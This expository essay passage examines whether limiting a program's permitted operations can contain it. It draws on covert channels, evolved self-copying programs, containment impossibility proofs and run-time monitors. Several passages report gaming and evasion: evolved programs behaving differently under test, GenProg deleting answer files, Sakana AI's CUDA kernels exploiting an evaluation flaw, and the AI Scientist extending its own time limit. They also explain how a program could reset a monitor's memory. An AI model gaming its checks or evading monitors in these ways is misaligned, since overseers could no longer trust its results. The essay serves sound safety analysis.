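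Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that systems can close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels slows them down unreasonably. One idea was to give each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity. Lipner doubted this was possible, because users can also check the time outside the system.

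Object capabilities help with some of these channels. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects the claim that capability systems can't enforce confinement. But Miller's later model describes ideal systems, so it leaves out covert channels such as running time and disk load, which depend on how a real system works. A program can't leak secrets it never receives, so the surest protection is to keep them out of its input.

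### When another program executes the output

FlashFill has already written working code. For an extended version of FlashFill, Gulwani's colleague Rishabh Singh needed code that gives the country for each international dialling code. He copied a table from Wikipedia into Excel and typed the first two results, beginning with `case 355: return "Albania";`. FlashFill filled in more than 200 rows. Singh pasted the column into Visual Studio, an application for writing software, and the code compiled. The job took less than a minute, though he had expected it to take about an hour.

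FlashFill's short list of operations did not make this code safe. The program copied whatever was in the country column into the source code. If one cell had contained a closing quotation mark followed by a command to delete a file, the program would have copied that too.

A program can also produce output that lets other software do a computation the program can't do itself. FlashFill can't add, but Bill Harris got it to turn "Alpha 10 Beta 20 Charlie 30" into "10+20+30", which Excel could then add up.

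A program in the one-byte language can output any text by repeating its output instruction, and that text can be a program in another language. If a Python interpreter with full system access runs the text, the original program can do anything that interpreter can, regardless of its own list of permitted operations.

Operators therefore have to restrict whatever reads the output. Under Lampson's similar rule for calls, if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the called program must be confined too. Here, the software that executes the output would need its own list of permitted operations, none with an outside effect that the operators have ruled out. Operators can also restrict the output's format. If the receiving software accepts only whole numbers from 1 to 10 and never treats them as commands, the operators have ten cases to check.

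Software that receives a program's output can also act on it without executing it. When developers train language models to write code, they often use test results as rewards, and a training program adjusts the model's weights based on those rewards. Fu and colleagues excluded problems that had only one public test if the question already contained that test. Otherwise, a model could earn the reward by writing a program that just prints the expected answer. That program would only print text, but its test result would still change the model's weights.

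### When a person acts on the output

Suppose the sales program reports that a shop sold 9,000 umbrellas when it actually sold 900, and the manager orders thousands more. The program used "add a line to the report" exactly as the operators allowed. They could remove that operation, but then the program would be useless.

A program's effects include whatever people are willing to do based on its answer, so shortening its output is not enough to contain it. A program that can print only "yes" or "no" has very little room to hide a message, but if a bank uses it to decide on loans, a wrong "no" can cause someone to lose a house.

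Lampson mentions this kind of harm only briefly. Even if a service can't access anything it shouldn't, it "may not perform as advertised", and he sees no general technical solution short of certifying the program. He notes that an incorrect output leaves the customer with evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves none.

This evidence is useful only if someone checks it. The manager can count the umbrellas before ordering more, and the bank can have a loan officer review each refusal. Such checks can make premise 4 more plausible, but they depend on the people who read the output, and a permitted list doesn't limit what those people do.

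## Behaviour nobody listed, built from permitted operations

A program does nothing beyond its instructions, but knowing all the permitted instructions is not enough to foresee what programs will do with them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains that for many programs, nobody can find out the result without running them. Premise 2 requires only that the operators know that no combination of permitted operations has an outside effect they have ruled out. They can sometimes know this about programs whose behaviour they cannot otherwise predict.

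### Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes the first version of Tierra, which had 32 instructions. He wanted the list to be truly short, and he noticed that instruction counts can mislead. In Core War, a game where programs try to destroy each other in a shared memory, some versions of the language have only ten operations, but each operation comes with one or two numbers and several ways to interpret them. Ray calculates that the list has about 10^11 entries if every combination counts as a separate instruction. Tierra's instructions carry no numbers, so a program that needs the number 5 has to build it by flipping the lowest bit of 0 to get 1, shifting left twice to get 4, and flipping the lowest bit again.

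Jumps also work without numeric addresses. Two of the 32 instructions, written here as 0 and 1, do nothing and serve as labels. A jump followed by the labels 0001 goes to the nearest place in memory with the opposite pattern, 1110.

Each run began with a single program, the ancestor, which Ray wrote by hand. It has 80 instructions and does nothing except copy itself. It finds the labels at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, reserves that much free memory, and calls a routine that copies its instructions one at a time. The copy then starts running as a separate program.

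The shared memory holds 60,000 instructions. Once it is about 80% full, the system removes programs to make room, mostly old ones and ones that cause many errors. It also flips a random bit about once every 10,000 instructions executed, and more often during copying. A program may write only to its own memory and the space reserved for its copy, but it may read and execute other programs' code.

One flipped bit is enough to produce a parasite. In the ancestor, the label 1100 marks the copying routine, and 1110 marks the end of the program. If an error turns the first label into the second, the program finds its "end" too early and calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80. It copies only those 45, so the copy lacks the copying routine. When the copy calls that routine, the system searches the surrounding memory for the label and finds it in a neighbour, whose code the copy then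 uses to copy itself. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop.

Later programs were more elaborate:

- Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite got round the resistance.
- Hyper-parasites took over any parasite that used their copying routine. They replaced the address and length in the parasite's processor with their own, so that from then on the parasite copied the hyper-parasite.
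- Some 61-instruction programs could copy themselves only next to similar programs, because each relied on its neighbour to pass on a jump.
- A 27-instruction program exploited this arrangement by sitting between two of them and intercepting the jump.

In one run of 2.56 billion instructions, programs of 1,180 different lengths appeared, and 367 of these lengths reached at least five programs.

None of this required an instruction outside the original 32, and no parasite broke the rule about writing to memory. Ray could have stopped the first parasites by forbidding programs to execute each other's code. But he was studying how diversity evolves, and much of the diversity came from programs exploiting each other, so the extra rule would have removed much of it.

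Tierra's programs copied themselves only inside the simulated memory, but they indirectly affected the host's disk, although Ray says that nothing connects Tierra's world to the physical one. A separate part of the simulator saved each new kind of program to disk after the program had copied itself twice, with at least one exact copy. Over several days it saved more than 29,000 kinds. The programs had no instruction for writing to a disk, but they caused the host to do it by copying themselves accurately. In Miller's terms, they had the authority to add files without the permission to do so. This was harmless, but a long enough run could have filled the disk unless the host set a limit.

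### Copying from a random start

Ray supplied Tierra with a program that could already copy itself. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts Tierra with systems in which copying appears by itself, such as John Koza's experiments, where a random search found self-copying Lisp programs.

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues looked for the same thing in several languages, mainly BFF, a variant of Brainfuck with ten instructions. BFF replaces Brainfuck's input and output instructions with two that copy a byte from one position in memory to another, and adds two that move the second position. A program and its data share the same memory, so BFF programs, unlike AI Programmer's, can modify themselves. They have no way to send anything out.

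A typical run starts with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so most of a random program does nothing. In each round, the computer picks random pairs of programs, without scoring or rewarding any of them. It joins each pair end to end and runs the result as one program, stopping after it has read at most 8,192 characters. It then separates the halves and puts them back.

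In 40% of 1,000 such runs, self-copying programs took over the population within 16,000 rounds. One of these programs contains a short loop that copies one character on each pass. The reading position moves right while the writing position moves left, so the copy comes out backwards, but it still matches the original because the program reads the same in both directions.

The other languages gave very different results:

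| Language | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BFF | Random 64-byte programs | Takeover in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds |
| A variant of Forth, an established programming language | Random programs in pairs | Takeover in almost all of 1,000 runs within 1,000 rounds |
| The instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor | Random 16-byte programs on a grid | Several generations of self-copying programs, with later ones displacing earlier ones |
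| Subleq | Random programs in pairs | No self-copying programs after billions of executions |

Subleq, a language with only one instruction, can compute anything. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote a 60-byte Subleq program that copied itself, and it often took over when they added it to a random population. They then designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but no self-copying program appeared by chance in either language. In the Forth variant, by contrast, a single byte can copy itself. The researchers suspect that the length of the shortest self-copying program strongly affects whether one appears, though it is probably not the only factor. A reader of the four instruction sets would see that all of them allow copying, but would struggle to predict where it would appear.

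The Z80 experiment also shows how an interpreter can confine instructions from a real machine. Each pair of programs shares 32 bytes of memory. The interpreter divides every address a program requests by 32 and uses the remainder. A request for address 1,000 goes to address 8, and no request can reach memory outside the pair's 32 bytes. The operators can be sure of this without knowing which programs will evolve, provided the interpreter always divides correctly.

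### How rare the unexpected behaviour is

The 2024 experiments seemed to show that self-copying arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. In 1,000 short runs of 128 rounds, self-copying programs took over only three times, so the random starting programs could not explain most takeovers in the longer runs. Switching off random mutation made little difference to those longer runs. But when the experimenters put one hand-written copier into each random population, it took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time, so many copiers could have appeared and vanished unnoticed.

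In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same Google team, tested for individual copiers. Their detector pairs a program with random bytes, runs the pair, then pairs the result with new random bytes and runs it again, for five runs in total. It repeats this test several times with different random bytes. A program counts as a copier if at least 48 of its 64 bytes come through consistently.

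With this test, they compared the interacting population with simply generating programs at random:

| Method | Programs tested per copier found, on average |
|---|---|
| Interacting population | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the reading and writing positions exactly one program length apart. Once the random generator favoured useful bytes, it found copiers far faster than the population did. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful way to search, which weakens the earlier explanation.

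They also tried to prevent self-copying by cancelling interactions. In the strictest version, the system undid any interaction that copied anything, so programs could change only by adding 1 to a byte or subtracting 1 from it. This rule stopped copiers from taking over and made them take much longer to appear, but 40% of runs still produced one within 50 million rounds.

If one random program in 29 million shows a behaviour, someone checking a permitted list can discover it by sampling, without any theory of the language. But there are about 10^154 different 64-byte programs, so a possible behaviour can be far too rare to turn up in any practical sample. A behaviour will also appear much more often than random sampling predicts if a search later rewards it.

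### When programs behave differently in tests

Operators could test each new program in isolation and discard it if it did something they did not want. Charles Ofria tried this with self-copying programs that earned extra processor time for performing tasks, according to Lehman and colleagues. He wanted to stop the programs from copying themselves any faster. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

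Copying speeds stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so the test never measured their real speed. He changed the test inputs to match those in the normal environment, but speeds still rose. The programs now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time, at random. A program that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and those that passed could then copy themselves faster.

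The method that finally worked was to follow each family of programs in the normal environment and remove any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors. No program had to understand the earlier test to evade it, because the test removed programs that copied themselves quickly during it and left the others to multiply.

A shorter list of permitted operations would have helped only if it had removed the programs' ability to respond to input or vary their behaviour at random. Without input, they could not have performed the tasks the experiment depended on.

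### Searching for something useful

In program synthesis, developers often hope for a program they didn't foresee. In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google presented AutoML-Zero, which used evolutionary search to build whole machine-learning algorithms from about 65 mathematical operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. Each candidate algorithm had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions, and one to learn from the correct answers.

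The list of 65 operations contained no neural networks and no method for training them, but the search produced small neural networks that learned by backpropagation, the standard method of working backwards from an error to adjust each weight. When examples were scarce, it also found a way of adding noise that resembled dropout, a technique people had invented to keep networks from memorising their training data. Someone reading the list might not have predicted these results, but could have seen that none of the operations opened a file.

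AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, wrote short sorting routines in a small subset of x86 assembly language. It added one instruction at a time and earned rewards for programs that were correct and fast. For sorting three numbers, it found a routine of 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. Its routines went into a widely used C++ library.

A restricted list makes this kind of program unusually easy to check. If a short routine can only copy and compare numbers, its behaviour depends on their order, not their size. Three numbers can be in 13 orders, counting ties, so a routine that sorts all 13 correctly will sort any three numbers correctly. If the program could also add and multiply, 13 tests would not be enough, because it might do something different for one particular number.

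DreamCoder, a system by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, adds new operations to its own set by combining existing ones. It solves a set of small programming tasks, looks for combinations of operations that occur in several solutions, and names the useful ones so that it can use each as a single operation in harder tasks. In one experiment, it learned to find the largest number in a list, then the nth largest, and then to sort the list by taking the nth largest for each position in turn. Its developers estimated that finding an equivalent program by brute force from the original operations would take about 10^72 years.

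The new operations save search time but add no authority, because each one only abbreviates a combination of the original operations. They still make the list harder to review, since a short program may expand into a very long one. But if the original operations are harmless in every combination, the abbreviations are harmless too and need no separate review.

These systems all depended on a small set of operations to make the search manageable. Language models changed that, because they can propose plausible code in ordinary programming languages. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses its Gemini models to revise programs and keeps the versions that score well. It found a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the previous best needed 49.

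AlphaEvolve's users put marker comments around the blocks of code that it may change, and the rest of the program stays fixed. OpenEvolve, an open-source version, and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve also use marked blocks. The markers limit where new code goes but not what it can do. For example, if a marked block is meant to choose a van's next delivery address, a model could add a line of Python there that deletes the file of addresses, without changing any code outside the block. Whatever runs the program therefore has to contain it.

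### High scores for the wrong reason

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated measure in a way its author did not want. It does not require malice or any understanding of the measure, because a search keeps whatever scores well, and an easy trick may score as well as the intended solution.

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 surprising results in digital evolution, many of which involved gaming the objective, from the researchers who had witnessed them. They chose striking cases from 90 submissions, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often. The cases differ in how much a shorter list of permitted operations would have helped to prevent them.

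#### The deleted answers

Several cases involve automatic program repair. GenProg evolved corrections for C programs that failed their tests. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) look back on it in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* and consider many of its design choices less important than its demonstration that a computer could produce useful corrections at all. Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, applied the same approach to Java byte code and x86 assembly, which are closer to what the machine executes.

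In one experiment, which Lehman and colleagues attribute to Schulte and colleagues, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were still broken. One program had deleted the files with the correct output. The scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing, so all the other programs benefited too.

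A list without file deletion would have prevented this. In assembly code, however, there may be no separate "delete file" instruction to remove. On Linux, one instruction can make any system call, and the program selects the call by number. Ray's point about Core War applies here, because a single entry on the list can have hundreds of different effects. To forbid only deletion, the operators would need to filter system calls.

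The filter wouldn't affect a program under repair that only transforms text, but one that creates temporary files and removes them afterwards would stop working properly, and the repair system might then reject good corrections. The filter also wouldn't stop a program with permission to write to the answer file from emptying it. It would be less disruptive to keep the answers where the evolved programs can't reach them, and to give no points when a file is missing.

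#### The empty list and the sleeping programs

GenProg had to repair a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it contains no numbers out of order.

Removing operations from the list could not have prevented this without also ruling out a correct sorting program, which has to return an empty list when its input is empty. The test was at fault, and a better one would also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, which takes only a little more computing time.

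In another project, the score limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that stayed within the limit by sleeping forever, which uses no processor time. Removing the sleep operation was possible, but it would have broken programs that need to pause, and a program could still have waited indefinitely for input that never arrived. A limit on elapsed time, measured by a clock outside the program, would cover both cases and affect only programs that need longer than the limit.

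#### A move too far away

In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry used an evolved neural network that could express very large coordinates. It evolved to win many games by placing a mark extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded the board they held in memory to include the distant mark, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

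The network's only permitted operation was to choose a square, and the move was legal. But the operation took two numbers of almost any size, and their size caused the harm. The organisers could have prevented most of the crashes by allowing only squares within, say, 100 of an existing mark. This would have ruled out few useful moves, since they are nearly always close to the other marks. Strictly speaking, it would also have changed the game, because the board would no longer have been infinite at every turn.

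The crash happened in the opponents' programs, so it is also a failure of premise 4. If those programs had stored only the occupied squares, a distant mark would have used no more memory than a near one.

#### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

The same thing happens with language models, and not only when they rewrite their own software, as the AI Scientist did when it extended its time limit. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The company reported that many of these kernels were 10 to 100 times faster than the usual code.

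Outside users tested the kernels and found that some of the reported gains were not real. Sakana AI then reported that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct results. The company apologised, strengthened the evaluation and said it would revise its claims.

Flaws of this kind can arise from an ordinary operation. Suppose the evaluation program calculates the correct answer with trusted code and then releases the memory it used. A kernel then requests memory for its own result and receives the same area, which still holds the correct answer. If the kernel returns that memory unchanged, it passes the correctness check and records a very short runtime because it calculated nothing.

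The operators could not remove access to memory, since a kernel that can't read or write memory is useless. They could replace the operation that allocates memory without clearing it with one that clears it first. That would stop this particular trick, but clearing memory takes time, and kernels are meant to be fast. The evaluation program could instead run the new kernel before calculating the correct answer, so that the answer is not yet in memory. This does not slow the finished kernel and leaves the list of operations unchanged.

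## What can be proved about every program in a restricted language

Running a program shows what it does on that run. Operators would often rather inspect the program first to find out whether it will ever do something they have ruled out. In a Turing-complete language, no test can answer that kind of question correctly for every program. In a restricted language, however, people can prove some statements about all programs without looking at any particular one.

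### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Suppose there were one, halts(p, x), that always finished and always gave the right answer. A programmer could then use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program p and does the following:

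1. Work out halts(p, p), which is whether p stops when it receives its own text as input.
2. If the answer is yes, loop forever.
3. If the answer is no, stop.

When Contrary takes its own text as input, it loops forever if halts predicts that it will stop, and it stops if halts predicts that it will loop. The prediction is wrong either way, so halts can't exist.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the undecidability of the halting problem to every question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Suppose a test could recognise every program that doubles its input. To find out whether program *a* stops on input *i*, write a new program that first runs *a* on *i*, ignores the result, and then doubles its own input. If *a* stops on *i*, the new program doubles its input; otherwise, it never gives an answer. The test for doubling would therefore solve the halting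 problem. The same construction works for other behaviour, with that behaviour in place of doubling.

Rice's theorem does not cover questions about how a program is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a Turing machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting.

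The exception for questions that have the same answer for every program matters more for permitted lists. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) cites "This agent only accesses approved APIs" as a property that no analysis can decide for arbitrary programs. (An API is an interface through which one program uses another's services.) This is true of a general-purpose language, in which some programs contact unapproved services and others don't. If the language has no way to contact an unapproved service, every program has the property, so there is no need to analyze each one for it.

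### The case against total containment

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the halting problem to a machine far more intelligent than any human. They make these assumptions:

- The machine runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output.
- R can simulate any Turing machine, and D can include any input for one.
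- R's language has at least one operation, HarmHumans(), that harms people and takes a finite time.
- To contain the machine, a controller must stop R from running on D if this would harm people, and allow it otherwise.

The controller therefore needs a test, Harm(R, D), that is always right. For any Turing machine T and input I, Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program that runs T on I and then carries out HarmHumans(). Running T harms nobody, they say, because a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world. So the program harms people exactly when T halts on I. A test that was right about all such programs would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

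The derivation is valid, so any dispute must be about the assumptions. A list of permitted operations is meant to make the third assumption false. If no combination of permitted operations harms anyone, nobody can write the second half of the program, and the correct answer to Harm(R, D) is always no. The proof relies on one such case. T can be any program, yet Alfonseca and colleagues can be sure it is harmless because it has no access to anything outside.

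"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" considers restricted programs but rejects them for this purpose. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has some desired property, is available only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs. The paper argues that a superintelligence would need a Turing-complete language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. This is a good reason not to limit what the machine can compute, but it does not show that the machine's outside effects must be unlimited. Still, a machine that manages an epidemic needs operations with large effects, such as ordering drugs or closing schools, and some combination of those would harm people. For a machine like that, the assumption about HarmHumans() is realistic and premise 2 is false.

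### Refusing programs that nobody can check

The last assumption on the list is also stricter than containment as defined here. A controller that refused to run anything would prevent every harmful action, but Alfonseca and colleagues would not count it as a solution because it would also stop harmless programs. Operators need a test that never passes a harmful program, but they can accept one that sometimes refuses a harmless program.

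The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes a related objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers choose particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. A designer could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. CSER adds that a program may be predictable in principle and still too complex to predict in practice. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reads the theorem the same way and recommends designing a system so that its safety has a proof before anyone deploys it, rather than looking for a proof after building it.

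A cautious test is easy to write. For example, in a language where programs can reach files only through file operations, the test could reject any program whose text contains one. It would also reject a program whose only file operation is in a section that never runs.

More elaborate tests refuse fewer harmless programs, but in a Turing-complete language with a file operation, even these must refuse some. Suppose a test eventually passed every program that never opens a file, and no others. Operators could run the test on a program while also running the program in a sealed simulation. Either the test would eventually pass the program, or the program would eventually open a file in the simulation. Operators could therefore find out whether any given program ever opens a file, and they could use that to solve the halting problem.

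*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) shows that a rulebook of n bits can't certify every compliant plan that is n bits long.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that any practical test will have, at best, an error rate that is very small but not zero. Operators can limit those errors to rejecting harmless programs by refusing whatever they can't check. That is tolerable when engineers submit a few programs a week and can rewrite the ones that fail, but it is more serious for an evolutionary search that produces thousands of programs a minute. A proof that covers the whole language would be better for such a search.

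### Statements that every operation preserves

An invariant is a statement that is true at the start of a run and stays true after every step. We can prove an invariant for a whole language by showing that it is true at the start and that no operation can turn it from true to false. It is then true after one step, therefore after two, and so on for as long as the program runs. The order of the operations doesn't matter, so the proof covers every program.

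One example is an interpreter for Brainfuck, the eight-instruction language that AI Programmer uses, with a tape of 1,000 memory cells numbered 0 to 999. The pointer starts at cell 0. The host opens one channel for input and one for output before the run. The two statements to prove are "the program has opened no file" and "the pointer is between 0 and 999".

| Instruction | Files opened by the program | Pointer |
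|---|---|---|
| `>` | No change | Goes up by 1, so it leaves the tape if it was at 999 |
| `<` | No change | Goes down by 1, so it leaves the tape if it was at 0 |
| `+` and `-` | No change | No change |
| `.` and `,` | No change, since both channels are already open | No change |
| `[` and `]` | No change | No change |

The first statement follows from the list alone. The program has opened no file at the start, and none of the eight instructions opens one. This holds whether or not anyone understands the program, and whether or not it halts.

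The second statement is false for the instructions as they stand, because the program `<` moves the pointer off the tape in one step. To make it true, the interpreter must stop the program before running `>` at cell 999 or `<` at cell 0. Then `>` runs only from cell 998 or lower, so it can't move the pointer above 999. Similarly, `<` can't move it below 0. The other six instructions don't move the pointer, so the statement is now an invariant.

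These checks keep every program on the tape, so nobody has to identify in advance the programs that would otherwise run off it. If the tape had a left end but continued forever to the right, a program could carry out any calculation and, if it finished, move left until it ran off the end. A test that identified all such programs in advance would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

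The proof about files also depends on the pointer staying in bounds. If the interpreter is written in C and the pointer reaches 1,000, a `+` instruction changes a byte that belongs to something else, possibly to the interpreter itself. The interpreter may then no longer carry out the eight instructions correctly, so the fact that none of them opens a file no longer proves that the program can't open one. Real interpreters and verifiers have had faults of this kind.

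A proof about all programs can establish only what they all have in common. "The program sorts its input correctly" is true of some Brainfuck programs and false of others, so it can't be an invariant of the language and has to be proved for each program individually. Most of the effects that operators want to rule out are different, because operators want every program to avoid them.

*Tether* (2026) uses this kind of proof for AI agents. It starts from a policy that governs the agent's actions, an initial state and a description of a bad state, such as one in which a secret has leaked. A language model tries to write a proof that no sequence of permitted actions leads to the bad state, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts it only if every step is correct. The model can also propose a sequence that might reach the bad state. The policy in the experiments has 24 rules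 and many lists of permitted items and exceptions, so a reader could easily miss a harmful combination.

### What a run-time monitor can enforce

The checks on the pointer are a simple run-time monitor, which examines each step a program is about to take and stops the program if that step would break a rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, shows that a monitor that can't predict what the program will do next, or what it might have done instead, can enforce only safety properties, meaning rules that some "bad thing" never happens. A run that breaks such a rule does so at a definite point, and nothing later can undo the violation.

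One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read one:

| State | The program tries to read a file | The program tries to send a message |
|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allow, and change the state to "file read" | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Stop the program |

The program may use both operations, but not in the order that could leak a file. A permitted list that doesn't track earlier operations would have to exclude one of them. A monitor can therefore keep premise 2 true in some cases where operations are harmless alone but harmful in combination. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) makes the general point about AI agents in its subtitle, *Why Per-Action Authorization Does Not Compose in LLM Agents*.

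No monitor of this kind can enforce certain other rules, such as a rule against revealing a secret. A program might read a secret and then output 0. Whether this reveals anything depends on what the program would have output if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. It could enforce a stricter rule, such as no output after reading the secret, but that would also stop programs whose output doesn't depend on the secret.

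A monitor also cannot force something good to happen. In Schneider's example, once a seller has received payment, a monitor can stop the seller's program from doing anything except deliver the service, but the program can still do nothing.

A monitor can't enforce some time limits by stopping a program. Suppose no user may wait more than ten seconds for a printer. The ten seconds may run out even if the monitor stops the program, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can prevent a violation by stopping the program before it takes another step. It can also enforce a rule that a program may run for only ten seconds, because it only has to stop the program in time.

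According to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), later researchers showed that monitors can enforce more rules if they can suppress actions and reinsert them. In the sales example, such a monitor could hold back the payment until the seller delivered the service.

Two monitors can watch the same program, which then has to obey both sets of rules, and stopping it early never breaks a safety property. But a monitor depends on an accurate description of the actions it watches for. The rule about files, for example, works only if the monitor recognises every way the program can send a message, and Schneider warns that there may be many, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The program must also be unable to change the monitor's memory, which is premise 3 again. Otherwise it could read a file and then reset the state to "no file read yet".

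A monitor can force every program to halt by limiting its steps, as AI Programmer does. The proof uses another invariant. A counter starts at 10,000 and goes down by 1 with each instruction, so the steps taken and the steps left always add up to 10,000. The interpreter stops the program when the counter reaches 0, so no program takes more than 10,000 steps.

With a step limit, a computer can answer even questions about one particular program by trying every input. An addition program that reads two bytes has 65,536 possible inputs. At 10,000 steps each, checking them all takes at most about 655 million steps, which a computer can run in a few seconds. If the program reads ten bytes, there are about 10^24 possible inputs, too many to try. The limit also stops some useful programs. When a program reaches step 10,000, an observer can't tell whether it needed one more step or would have run forever.

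### Building a system from approved parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole AI systems. They call a system aligned if a "judge function", given the system's input and output, always approves the output. No test can recognise all aligned systems. They illustrate this with a model that runs the test on its own code and then does the opposite of what the test predicts, much as Contrary does.

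One proposal is to build aligned systems instead of trying to recognise them. The builders start with a finite set of models and operations, and prove that each model is aligned and that each operation, applied to aligned models, gives another aligned model. Any finite combination of these models and operations is then aligned too, just as a theorem is true if it follows from true axioms.

Everything depends on the proof that the operations preserve alignment, and this varies with the property. Suppose a shop has small programs that read a price and return a new one. The following table shows whether three properties of parts A and B carry over to combinations of them, assuming that the tests and conditions themselves always finish and open no files:

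| Combination | Opens no file | Always halts | Changes the price by at most £10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, depending on a test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, then B | Yes | Yes | No |
| A, repeated a number of times fixed in advance | Yes | Yes | No |
| A, repeated until some condition is met | Yes | No | No |

"Opens no file" carries over to every combination, because the combined program does nothing that its parts don't do. The £10 rule does not carry over when one part runs after another. If A raises the price from £100 to £110 and B raises it from £110 to £120, the judge approves both changes, but the combined program has raised the price by £20. The rule compares each part's output with that part's input, and B's input is already £10 above the shop's starting price. A rule that the price must always end up between £1 and £500 would carry over, because the last part's output is also the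 output of the whole program.

This is consistent with Melo and colleagues, who require operations that preserve the property. "A, then B" would not be on their list under the £10 rule. But almost every useful system does one thing after another, so the builders would have to find another rule or check the system as a whole.

Melo and colleagues describe such a check. Their judge function examines the final output, and if it rejects that output, the system returns a harmless substitute. In the example, the shop would keep the old price of £100. This works for any model that always halts, provided that the judge function also always halts and always accepts the substitute. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing a judge function that captures what people want. Even a correct judge function may cover too short a period. If the shop runs the program every day, ten accepted changes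 can raise the price by £100. To prevent that, the judge function would need a record of earlier prices, much as Schneider's monitor needs a record of whether the program has read a file.

Melo and colleagues give halting special attention in their proposal because a judge can't assess an output that never arrives. One layer of a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with a finite number of layers always finishes. A language model runs its network again for each new piece of text and normally stops when it produces an end marker. That might never happen, so developers also set a maximum length. If a programmer then puts the model inside an agent that keeps calling it until a task is done, halting is no longer guaranteed. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee with a counter for the whole agent.

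Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a goal that includes a growing penalty for time, so that stopping eventually becomes the best choice. This safeguard is weaker than a counter because it works only if the system pursues the goal its designers gave it, and whether an AI does so is the question they set out to address.

Their claim that halting makes other properties decidable is true if the number of possible inputs is finite, even if it is enormous. There are about 10^1,888 possible black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, with one byte per pixel. If inputs can be of any size, halting is not enough. For any program a and input i, there is a second program that reads a number x, simulates a on i for x steps, and returns 1 if a has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. The second program always halts, and Meyer and Ritchie's loop language can express it. But it returns 0 for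 every x exactly when a never halts on i, so no test can determine, for all programs of this kind, whether they always return 0.

Melo and colleagues say that halting does not make a system aligned, but makes alignment checkable by a computer in principle. Gumbau Mezquita thinks this is too little. He accepts that exhaustive search can verify one fixed, finite system, but says that in the worst cases the search would take far too long. He compares it to chess, which has around 10^44 positions, too many for any computer to examine one by one. He also proves that no algorithm can verify a safety property across all possible finite systems. He thinks a self-modifying AI needs that wider guarantee, because nobody knows in advance which system it will become.

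This objection is strong against checking systems after they are built, but weaker against building them from approved parts, because that method doesn't search through all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a property will survive a system's next modification, but this theorem applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack. "Opens no file" is true of every program in the eight-instruction language, so replacing one with another can't make it false while the interpreter stays the same.

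## Whether code that rewrites itself as it runs can do more

A Brainfuck program that rewrote itself while running still couldn't open a file, as long as the new code used only permitted instructions. An interpreter can enforce that restriction, but a processor running the code directly might not.

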